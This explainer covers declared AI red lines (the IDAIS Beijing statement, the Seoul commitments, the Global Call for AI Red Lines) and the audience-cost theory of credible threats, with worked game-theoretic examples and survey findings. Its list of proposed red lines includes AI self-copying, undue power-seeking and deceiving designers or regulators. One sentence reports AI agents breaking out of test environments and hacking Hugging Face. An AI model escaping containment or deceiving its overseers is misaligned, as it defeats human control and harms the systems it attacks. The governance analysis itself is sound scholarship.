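# Audience costs and empty threats when AI red lines are declared by actors who cannot enforce them

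## AI red lines and who has declared them

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a publicly declared limit on what an AI system may do, be able to do or be used for. Since 2024, scientists, campaign groups, governments and AI companies have declared, for example, that no system should copy itself without human permission or help anyone design a biological weapon. Many of these actors have no way to punish a developer who ignores them. A computer scientist can mostly only object, whereas a president can back a red line for another country with sanctions or troops.

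Scholars of international relations use the term "audience cost" for what leaders lose by making a public threat and not carrying it out, beyond what they would have lost by conceding without a threat. It is less obvious whether scientists, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and summits can incur audience costs, and the answer depends a good deal on what they committed themselves to. The issuer of a red line is the person, organisation or meeting that declares it, and the addressee is the government or company whose conduct the issuer wants to change. A crossing is an event that meets the terms of the line.

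*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on the claim that some risks should be prohibited outright rather than managed. Campaigners for AI red lines rely on these precedents. The AI declarations are weaker than the treaties, though, because a treaty binds the states that ratify it, and the chemical weapons treaty also has a verification body that has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

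### Capabilities, behaviours and uses

An issuer could declare that no AI system should be able to carry out a cyberattack alone, that no system should ever carry one out, or that nobody should use a system for that purpose. These limits on capability, behaviour and use are crossed at different moments. A laboratory test can reveal a forbidden capability before anyone is harmed. The limit on behaviour is crossed when a system attacks something, and the limit on use is crossed when a person orders an attack, which leaves someone to prosecute.

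*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to illustrate the difference between red lines on use and on behaviour. A ban on use forbids an operator from deploying a system to monitor public spaces, even if the system is able to do it. A limit on behaviour requires the developer to build the system so that it refuses to track its owner's neighbours, even when the owner asks. The explainer argues that fines and liability cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control, so developers should have to prove compliance before release. It concedes that developers probably could not do this for many current systems built on large language models. Applied strictly, such a red line would keep much of the industry's current output off the market.

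Declared red lines do not always separate behaviours from capabilities. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a petition to governments organised by CeSIA and The Future Society, divides red lines into uses and behaviours, but describes behaviours as what AI systems "can do", which is a matter of capability. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a later Future Society report on a meeting of 76 experts in London, lists applications, capabilities and behaviours separately.

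### The Beijing statement of March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings that bring together leading AI scientists from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, convened the first in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and ended with IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories proposed five lines, as a list they expected to extend:

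- No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
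- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit capability, so a model could cross them inside a test environment without damaging anything. The line on power limits behaviour, and its meaning depends heavily on the word "unduly". The weapons line concerns the help a system gives people.

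The series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell among the signatories, along with governance scholars such as Gillian Hadfield and Xue Lan. It also lists a few people from industry, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This was well short of an endorsement, and no government signed.

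The signatories attached a roadmap for enforcing the red lines. They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, national regulators to adopt globally aligned rules, and developers to carry the burden of showing that their systems would stay within the limits. The only strong sanction they proposed was to restrict a country's access to global markets if an international audit found that its regulations fell short of the global standard. This would penalize countries with weak rules, and only indirectly a developer who built a forbidden system. States would also have to create the auditor and then shut each other out of their markets.

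The roadmap repeatedly says "we should" do things that no group of professors can do, such as introduce domestic registration. It uses "we will" only for adding to the list at future dialogues.

Three later meetings returned to the problem of enforcing the Beijing red lines, but each left enforcement to others. The Venice meeting in September 2024 focused on enforcement mechanisms, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), and proposed emergency agreements between states, safety assurance frameworks and research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that signatories at the fifth meeting, held in London in 2026, called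 on states to commit to coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

### The Seoul texts of May 2024

Two months after Beijing, the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul. Two of the texts it produced deal with thresholds for severe risk, one from companies and one from ministers. Neither contains the words "red line", but Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the companies were agreeing to set red lines, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* used the term about the ministers.

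Companies were the first to declare red lines at the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

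That last promise is a halt pledge. It differs from everything in the Beijing statement because the company making it can carry it out by stopping its own project. But the commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds (with input from "trusted actors"), judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may change its approach later if it publicly explains the change. Bengio welcomed the pledge to halt and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. More organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20.

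On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The United States signed but China did not, although a Chinese company had signed the day before. The ministers recognised that severe risks could arise if a model gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by replicating without permission. These concerns are close in substance to the Beijing lines, but the ministers did not forbid any of these things. They said they planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

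Unlike the scientists, the ministers could pass laws and fine companies, but they said only that they intended to draw lines later, and they attached no consequence to crossing them. Jackson and colleagues date the effort to set AI red lines from these Seoul texts. If a red line has to contain a limit, the effort is better dated from the Beijing statement.

### The Global Call of September 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared on 22 September 2025, timed for the UN General Assembly. Two NGOs, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. It launched with over 200 individual signatories and the support of more than 50 organisations; the campaign now reports over 300 signatories and over 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award, several former heads of state and government, and senior staff at leading AI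 companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted at the time.

The Global Call urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers offer examples, including AI control of nuclear launches and systems that nobody can switch off, but they state that the campaign endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to diplomats and scientists. An AI system therefore cannot violate the Global Call, though governments can fail to meet its demand by the deadline.

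The organisers' suggested next steps for the end of 2026 fall well short of the call's demand for operational rules with robust enforcement. They include a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that would launch treaty talks. A government that took either step could fairly claim to have followed the campaign's plan, while a critic could cite the text of the call and say the government had ignored it.

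The organisers acknowledge that no single global authority for AI exists. They envisage a binding treaty, national regulators who would license advanced systems and impose severe penalties, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Transformer's reporter thought the call unlikely to change much in practice, largely because of American opposition. That opposition continued in September 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

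Similar requests have continued. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines and said he would write to AI companies, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that in late November, weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year.

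### Who would have to act

| Who spoke | What the line says | Consequence named | Who would have to impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and governance experts at IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | No unapproved self-copying or self-improvement, undue power-seeking, substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous damaging cyberattacks, or consistent deception about these | Loss of market access for countries whose rules fail an international audit | Governments, and an auditor they would first have to create |
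| Sixteen AI companies, Seoul, 21 May 2024 | No model whose risks stay above the company's own threshold | The company does not develop or deploy the model | The company itself |
| Ministers of 27 countries and the EU at the AI Seoul Summit, 22 May 2024 | No limit yet, only a plan to identify thresholds for severe risk | None | Each government, in its own jurisdiction |
| NGOs and prominent individuals in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Governments should agree on red lines by the end of 2026; no specific line endorsed | "Robust enforcement mechanisms", with penalties left to future law | States, through a treaty, national regulators and an inspection body |

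The scientists and the NGOs name no penalty that they could impose themselves, though they had a few modest options. Researchers, for example, could have promised to resign from a company that crossed a line, stop collaborating with it, or advise their students against working there.

Zhipu belongs both to the group that declares red lines and to the group that can act on them. Its chief executive signed the Beijing statement, the company joined the Seoul commitments, and under its newer name, Z.ai, it endorsed the Global Call. It could stop building a model that crossed one of the Beijing lines, but only the Seoul text commits it to stop anything, and the company chooses the threshold for doing so.

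An AI system might do something that one of these declarations forbids. Some observers may think this happened in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Anyone the system harms would be harmed whether or not a group of scientists had declared a limit. It is harder to say who would be worse off because of the declaration. It could be the issuers, if audiences conclude that their lines mean nothing or that their warnings are unreliable. It could be the governments and companies that endorsed a limit and had some power to uphold it. The idea of red lines could also lose credibility, so that fewer people listen to the next issuer. It is also possible that nobody would be worse off, because no audience remembers the line by the time something crosses it.

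## What an audience cost is and how it can make a threat credible

Scholars developed the idea of audience costs to explain why anyone would believe a threat that would hurt whoever carried it out. After 1945 the United States wanted to deter attacks on its allies, but a nuclear war on their behalf would also have destroyed the United States. In 1954 its secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which even a minor attack on an ally could bring general nuclear war. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on the credibility of such commitments, recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that a president who faced a minor attack would have to choose between suicide and surrender, and that an adversary could guess he would surrender.

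Some threats do not have this problem. Schelling remarked in *Arms and Influence* (1966; passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, 2026) that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. An American president has obvious reasons to fight for California but would have to supply, in advance, the reasons to fight for France.

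Schelling's solution, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), was for the speaker to give up some freedom of choice. He later quoted the book's claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself" in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

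Governments have less drastic options. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. A government can also put its reputation at risk by signing a treaty or making a public promise. Scholars call all of these methods "tying hands". Unlike throwing out the steering wheel, a public promise still lets the government back down, but with a penalty, and the audience cost is part of that penalty.

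Tying hands can work for the weaker side. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that pedestrians deter trucks by walking in front of them against the lights. A collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver, but the driver still doesn't want one. The tactic works only if the pedestrian is actually in the road.

### A worked example

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, turned the idea into a formal model. He distinguished audience costs from the loss of whatever the dispute is about, which is the same no matter when the leader concedes. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, quote the passage where he makes this distinction before criticising the theory.

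Suppose that conceding a dispute is worth −2 to a leader and fighting over it is worth −5. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters. A leader who has made no public threat will concede. A public threat lowers the value of conceding by the audience cost and leaves the value of fighting unchanged.

| | No public threat | Threat with an audience cost of 1 | Threat with an audience cost of 4 |
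|---|---|---|---|
| Value of backing down | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| Value of fighting | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| What the leader does if the target resists | Concedes | Backs down | Fights |
| What a target who knows the numbers expects | A concession | An empty threat | A war |

The audience cost has to exceed 3, the difference between fighting and conceding. A smaller audience cost makes the leader worse off without changing what the leader does, and a target who knows this will ignore the threat. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, describes the same logic as a three-move game: a leader issues a challenge, the target concedes or resists, and the leader then fights or backs down. The target concedes only if it believes the leader would rather fight than face the public after backing down, and only if the prize is not worth a war to the target.

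The leader with an audience cost of 4 also takes a risk. If the target resists anyway, the leader loses 5, but would have lost only 2 by conceding quietly. Assuming the leader loses nothing if the target gives way, the threat is worth making only if the chance of that is above 60 percent, because a 40 percent chance of losing 5 is as bad as a certain loss of 2.

The threshold also rises as war becomes worse. If fighting were worth −50, the audience cost would have to exceed 48. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) describes the assumption that disapproval could ever be worse than war as demanding, although he concedes that leaders seldom do the fighting themselves.

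### Fearon's crisis, step by step

In the example the audience cost appears all at once, but in Fearon's model it grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Two states want the same prize, and at every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, which here can mean just holding out. If either attacks, both receive their payoffs from war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize and the one who backed down incurs the audience cost built up by then.

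Each leader knows how much war would harm their own side but has only a rough idea, formally a probability distribution, of how much it would harm the other. Facts that everyone can see, such as the size of the two armies, have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because leaders have already taken them into account in deciding whether to start it.

Fearon assumed that the audience cost grows during a crisis because he thought audiences had historically punished leaders who conceded after deploying troops more than those who conceded outright. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, suggests another reason. The longer a leader holds a hard line, the more people at home and abroad believe in the leader's resolve, so giving up does more damage to that reputation.

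Özyurt also works through a simple version of the game in which each side knows everything about the other. Two leaders, A and B, have the payoffs from the example, and the audience cost grows by 1 a week for A and by half that for B. After three weeks A would rather fight than back down, but B does not reach that point until the sixth week. If the crisis lasts three weeks, B will have to give way and lose a total of 3.5, because A will no longer back down. B can foresee this, so the prospect of A's audience cost makes B concede on the first day, when B loses only 2 and A has incurred no audience cost.

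Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. He expected democracies to have this advantage over authoritarian states, since voters can remove a leader who embarrasses them.

When neither leader knows how much the other dreads war, each learns by watching how long the other holds out. A leader who intends to give in will want to do so early, while the audience cost is still small, so those still holding out after several weeks are more likely to be willing to fight. This is the signalling effect, in which leaders reveal how resolved they are by accepting a growing audience cost. Fearon also derived a lock-in effect. A leader who began the crisis unwilling to fight can make so many public threats that fighting becomes the better option. If only one leader has reached that point, the other gives way. If both reach it before either learns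 that the other has, they go to war over something that neither would have fought for at the start.

A larger audience cost is not always an advantage. Özyurt changed one assumption and added leaders who never back down, whatever it costs them, and whom ordinary leaders can imitate by holding out. Consider A, whose audience cost grows at the rate *c*. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile for A only if B might give up in the meantime. For A to be exactly indifferent between waiting and quitting at time *t*, B must be giving up at the rate

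*c* / (*v* + *ct*),

where *v* is what A gains by winning, compared with conceding at the outset. If *v* is 10, B has to give up at a rate of 10 percent a week at the beginning. The same calculation for B, with its slower-growing cost, gives A a rate of only 5 percent. Since B gives up more readily, A has more reason to be impressed if B has not done so, and B acquires a reputation for resolve sooner. When stubborn leaders are common enough, or the prize is small relative to the cost of war, this reputation outweighs A's larger audience cost and B does better.

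### Tying hands and sinking costs

A leader could also show resolve by spending money. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) contrasts tying hands, which hurts the leader only if they fail to act, with sinking costs, which means paying up front for measures such as mobilising troops. In the worked example, mobilising lowers the leader's payoff by 1 whatever happens, to −3 for conceding and −6 for fighting, so the leader still concedes.

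Money spent in this way can persuade the target only by showing what kind of leader has spent it. In one of Slantchev's games, victory is worth 10 to a challenger and leaving things as they are is worth 0. Escalating costs a determined challenger 5 and an irresolute one 11. The irresolute challenger would finish at −1 even if the target surrendered immediately, so it does nothing. The target can infer that anyone who does escalate is prepared to fight. Sinking costs reveals a willingness that was already there, whereas tying hands can create one. (Slantchev notes that real mobilisations do some of both, because an army that has prepared for war expects to do better in it.)

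Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal. Tying their hands carries a greater risk of war, but they do better on average this way because they lose nothing if the target backs down.

In Slantchev's numerical example, an irresolute challenger believes there is a two-thirds chance that the opponent is weak and will yield, which is worth 10 to the challenger, and a one-third chance that the opponent is tough and will fight, which is worth −15. The average is 5/3, slightly better than doing nothing, so the challenger makes the public commitment despite a one-in-three risk of war with a tough opponent.

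Leaders may be unwilling to tie their hands this way. Reiter argues that states avoid doing so because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. Fearon treated the absence of bluffing in his model as a puzzle, since real leaders sometimes bluff.

### Why an audience would punish an empty threat

It is not obvious that voters should mind an empty threat, because a leader who threatens war and backs down when he meets resistance has kept the country out of a war. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, observed that most studies simply assumed that audiences would punish such a leader.

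The usual explanation for why voters punish a leader who backs down is that the retreat damages the country's credibility. Foreign governments will discount the next threat, including one that matters more, and voters can limit the damage by replacing the leader. A rival explanation, which Snyder and Borghard attribute to Alastair Smith, is that voters treat the retreat as evidence of incompetence. They cannot judge most foreign policy directly, but they can see that a leader got into a confrontation and had to back out of it. Fearon also mentioned national honour.

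These explanations imply different reactions to a leader who backs down. If voters care about credibility, they should punish even a plainly wise retreat, because foreigners saw it too. If they are judging competence, the leader might escape punishment by giving a good reason, such as new information that arrived after the threat.

In Slantchev's own account, citizens punish a leader for a policy they would have rejected if they had known what the leader knew. Punishment therefore depends heavily on how citizens find out, since the opposition has its own reasons to criticise and the press may be biased. *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* adds that voters' punishments need not follow their prior views on war and peace. Voters who dislike war could still punish a retreat if doing so gave future leaders better incentives.

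Other scholars doubt that there is any cost. Tomz lists some who think that citizens accept bluffing as a reasonable tactic, or care only about how the crisis turned out. A leader could even benefit, if the public prefers someone who tried over someone who gave in immediately.

### The conditions the mechanism needs

For an audience cost to make a threat credible, several things have to be true at once:

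- **The speaker threatens an action of their own.** A speaker who says that somebody else will respond has no decision to make when the moment comes, and so nothing to back down from.
- **The speaker has the means to carry it out.** Both leaders in Fearon's game can attack whenever they like.
- **Everyone can recognise the trigger and the response.** Snyder and Borghard point out that the public cannot pin down a leader who warned of unspecified consequences for some ill-defined action. The ministers at Seoul, who said only that they would identify thresholds later, ran little risk of this kind.
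- **An audience notices the failure and can punish it.** *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* argues that this takes opposition parties with a reason to expose a leader's blunders, and news media that most people can get access to. Elections alone are not enough.
- **The target understands all this.** Slantchev doubts that it always will. An autocrat may not believe that a few bad headlines could force a president into a war.

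A speaker without the means to act can suffer an audience cost without gaining any credibility from it. If the leader in the example with an audience cost of 4 had no army, backing down would still be worth −6, because the audience would be just as disappointed, but the leader could not fight. The target would know this and ignore the threat. Similarly, even if a scientist or an NGO loses something when an AI developer crosses a red line, it doesn't follow that the prospect of that loss would ever have deterred the developer.

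### Why large audience costs are hard to observe

The theory is hard to test by looking at what happened to leaders who made threats and backed down. Leaders who expect a severe punishment will avoid it, either by not making the threat or by carrying it out, so those who do back down are mostly the ones who had little to fear.

Suppose half of democratic leaders face an audience cost of 4 and half face a cost of 1, while every autocrat faces a cost of 1. With the payoffs from the example, only the leaders with a cost of 1 ever back down. A historian who studied every retreat would put the average audience cost at 1 for both democracies and autocracies and conclude that elections make no difference, even though the true average for democracies is 2.5. Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, demonstrated this bias with a formal model and computer simulations. Tests based on observed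 punishments understate both the average audience cost and the difference between kinds of government.

This defence of the theory is legitimate but rather convenient, because we would expect to see few punished leaders whether audience costs were large or did not exist. A review of Reiter's book published by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, says that a lack of clear examples should be a "red flag".

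The selection problem should be milder for speakers who cannot act. A president who fears the audience's disapproval can avoid it by carrying out the threat, but a group of professors cannot. Once a developer crosses their red line, the professors will face whatever disapproval there is. If powerless speakers do incur audience costs, those costs should be easier to observe than presidents' are. Some selection would remain, because people who expected to be embarrassed might word their red lines vaguely or not declare any.

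Researchers studying national leaders have tried to get around the problem by describing imaginary crises to survey respondents. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* instead estimates the costs that leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. Eighteen years after Fearon's 1994 article, Gartzke and Lupu wrote in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that there was still no compelling empirical case for or against the theory.

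## Whether audiences punish empty threats

In surveys published in 2007, Michael Tomz avoided the selection problem by deciding himself whether an imaginary president backed down. He told American adults that one country had invaded another. Some then read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that the president had threatened to send troops but didn't send them. Tomz assigned the versions at random, and the United States sent no troops in either, so any difference in approval had to come from the threat and the retreat.

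Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), who later repeated Tomz's experiment, report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that he found approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. Tomz varied the invader's government, motives and strength, and the American interests at stake, so that no single detail could produce the result. The penalty was larger if the president had also made a show of force. When explaining their disapproval, 72 percent of respondents objected that the president had said one thing and done another. In *Audience Costs Among the British Public*, Davies and Johns (2013) surveyed 2,235 people and found a penalty for prime ministers too, though the size of the penalty varied.

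Snyder and Borghard doubt that we can learn much about politics from such results. Someone who has just read a few sentences about a crisis, including the president's threat, can hardly miss that the president didn't carry it out, but voters who follow a real crisis through the news might easily overlook it.

### Leaders who give a reason

Real presidents also explain their decisions, so Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz added an explanation to the experiment in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). In their version, the president threatened to intervene, then backed down, saying that new information had made intervention unwise. Approval was 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for a president who had never made a threat. The difference was not statistically significant, but the audience cost had disappeared.

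If a leader can avoid punishment by citing new intelligence, the theory has a problem, because a foreign government can foresee the excuse and discount the threat. The experiment probably overstates how well the excuse works, though, because the researchers presented the new information as fact, while in practice an opposition party would call it a pretext.

Levy and colleagues wanted to know whether people punish leaders for breaking threats in particular or for inconsistency in general. If people dislike inconsistency in general, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. In the summer of 2014, the researchers recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into six groups.

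| What the president said | What the president did | Reason given | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | None | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | None | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |

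Threatening war and then backing out reduced a president's approval by 22 points compared with staying out without making a threat. Promising to stay out and then fighting reduced it by 12 points compared with threatening to fight and doing so. When new information gave the president a good reason to change course, the 12-point penalty disappeared, and backing out raised approval by 14 points compared with staying out without making a threat.

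Levy and colleagues were not sure why people forgave backing in (going to war after promising to stay out) more readily than backing out. Respondents were somewhat more likely to assume that a president who backed in had learned something new. They may also have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". The sample was young (86 percent were under 44), but the results were similar across subgroups.

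A summer 2021 repeat of the experiment, published as *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), again found a penalty for backing out but none for backing in. Surveys therefore provide fairly solid evidence that people punish abandoned threats, but not that they punish any broken commitment. Party loyalty seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump about equally for abandoning a threat, and that both were more lenient if he said that backing down served America's interest.

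### Disapproval of the threat itself

Tomz's comparison is flawed because the president who backed down had both made a threat and broken it, while the president who stayed out had done neither. A respondent who dislikes military threats would rate the first president lower even without caring about consistency. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separate the penalty for threatening force, which they call a belligerence cost, from the penalty for the gap between words and deeds, which they call an inconsistency cost, by including presidents who made a threat and carried it out. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance depends heavily on who a leader's supporters are, since hawks tend to object to inconsistency and doves to belligerence.

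Only the inconsistency cost can commit a leader to carrying out a threat. In the worked example, conceding is worth −2 to the leader, fighting is worth −5 and the audience cost is 4. If all 4 points are for inconsistency, backing down is worth −6 and the leader fights. If 3 of the 4 are for belligerence, the leader loses those 3 as soon as the threat is public, whatever happens next. Backing down is still worth −6, but fighting is now worth −8, so the leader backs down. An experiment that measured only the total would find an audience cost of 4 in both cases, which would not show whether the threat was credible.

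The figures from Levy and colleagues can roughly separate disapproval of belligerence from disapproval of inconsistency. Approval was 51 percent for staying out, 53 percent for threatening and fighting, and 29 percent for threatening and backing down. On average, their respondents did not mind belligerence but minded inconsistency a good deal. However, approval also reflects what people thought of the war itself, and an average can hide opposite reactions among hawks and doves.

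William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis suspect that much of the apparent audience cost is a judgement of competence. In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, they argue that respondents who read that a president backed down guess how the crisis will turn out, and blame the president for an outcome they dislike. In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), Nomikos reports that perceived incompetence lowered approval by 28 percent, far more than inconsistency did. The measured audience cost changed when the researchers told people whether Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When the advisers expected success, for instance, respondents thought less of a president who simply stayed out, which narrowed the gap between that president and the one who backed down.

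They also told some Americans the same story about a foreign leader. Americans have little reason to protect another country's reputation, yet they also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down. Nomikos infers that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general and will say so when a survey describes one. That disapproval would still be an audience cost to the politician. The result is mainly a problem for the explanation that voters are protecting their country's credibility.

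Other results favour the theory. Slantchev doubted that public disapproval could ever be worse for a leader than war, but Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that a president's rhetoric alone could change the size of the audience cost. In some circumstances the cost was so large that a president who cared only about approval would have done better to fight a war he would not win than to back down.

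More recent work has asked whether observers believe public threats more than private ones. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) reports an experiment in which Americans judged how likely countries were to stand firm in crises whose features varied at random. Both kinds of threat made a country seem more likely to stand firm. Public threats had a slightly larger effect, and the pattern of results suggested that domestic audience costs were the reason. However, the respondents were ordinary citizens, not the foreign governments that have to judge real threats.

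### Four assumptions about real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in actual crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They accept that inconsistency might hurt a leader, but only a little ("a penny, not a pound", in the words of their subtitle). They argue that the theory depends on four assumptions about leaders, publics and foreign governments, and that each is usually false.

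The theory assumes that leaders want to lock themselves in. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders usually want to keep their options open. They cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" far more often than they named a military response, and those who issued a clear ultimatum almost always intended to fight anyway. Dulles's doctrine of answering aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing" left the president free to choose almost any response.

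Vague threats leave room for excuses. A leader can say that the missiles were not offensive ones, that boycotting the Olympics was the response, or that retaliation will come later.

The theory also assumes that voters care about consistency separately from whether they like the policy. Snyder and Borghard think doves will be relieved when a leader abandons a threat of war, and hawks would have been angry at inaction even without the threat. The decisive evidence for audience costs would be a case where the public opposed force, the leader threatened to use it, and the public then punished the leader for not following through. Snyder and Borghard could not find a clear example.

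National honour is a rival explanation for much of what looks like an audience cost. A leader who ignores a foreign provocation can look weak without having threatened anyone. Schelling observed that a person who publicly declines an invitation to play chicken has already played. If silence would have hurt the leader just as much, the threat itself added no audience cost.

Finally, the foreign ruler being threatened would have to find out what the other country's voters think and conclude that they would punish the inconsistency itself. Psychologists have found that people tend to see their opponents as more united than they are, and to explain their opponents' actions by character rather than constraints. A ruler who thinks this way will focus on the president's resolve and pay little attention to the polls.

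Snyder and Borghard's point about flexibility is the least damaging of these objections to the theory. If leaders avoid clear threats because they fear being stuck with them, something must make those threats hard to abandon, and it could well be an audience cost. The point about policy is harder to answer, because the theory depends on people objecting to the broken threat itself.

### Four crises

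From a catalogue of international crises compiled by Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, Snyder and Borghard selected those in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian state. They then looked for the cases most favourable to the theory. These were crises with a clear ultimatum, preferably backed by a show of force, and crises in which people at home had argued about credibility or honour. If audience costs did not matter in these cases, they were unlikely to matter much elsewhere. For each crisis, they compared newspapers, speeches and any opinion polls from before, during and after the threat.

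The clearest ultimatum came in the Suez crisis of 1956. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal in July. On 30 October Britain and France demanded that he let their troops occupy positions along the canal, and gave him 12 hours to agree. When he refused, they bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days, after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

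Audience cost theory predicts that the crisis would hurt the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, but more of the public had opposed issuing the ultimatum than had supported it, by 49 percent to 34 percent in September. Just after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Eden had handled the crisis. His critics mostly blamed him for getting into it and for lying to Parliament about collusion with Israel. He resigned in January for health reasons, though a few hawkish colleagues may have encouraged him to go, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, became more popular.

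Britain and France did use some force, which could mean the threat was not quite empty, but Snyder and Borghard answer that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had carried it out. Eden's accountability to voters seems to have made the threat less believable to Nasser, the opposite of what the theory predicts. After Nasser saw film of an anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square, he dropped his plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla.

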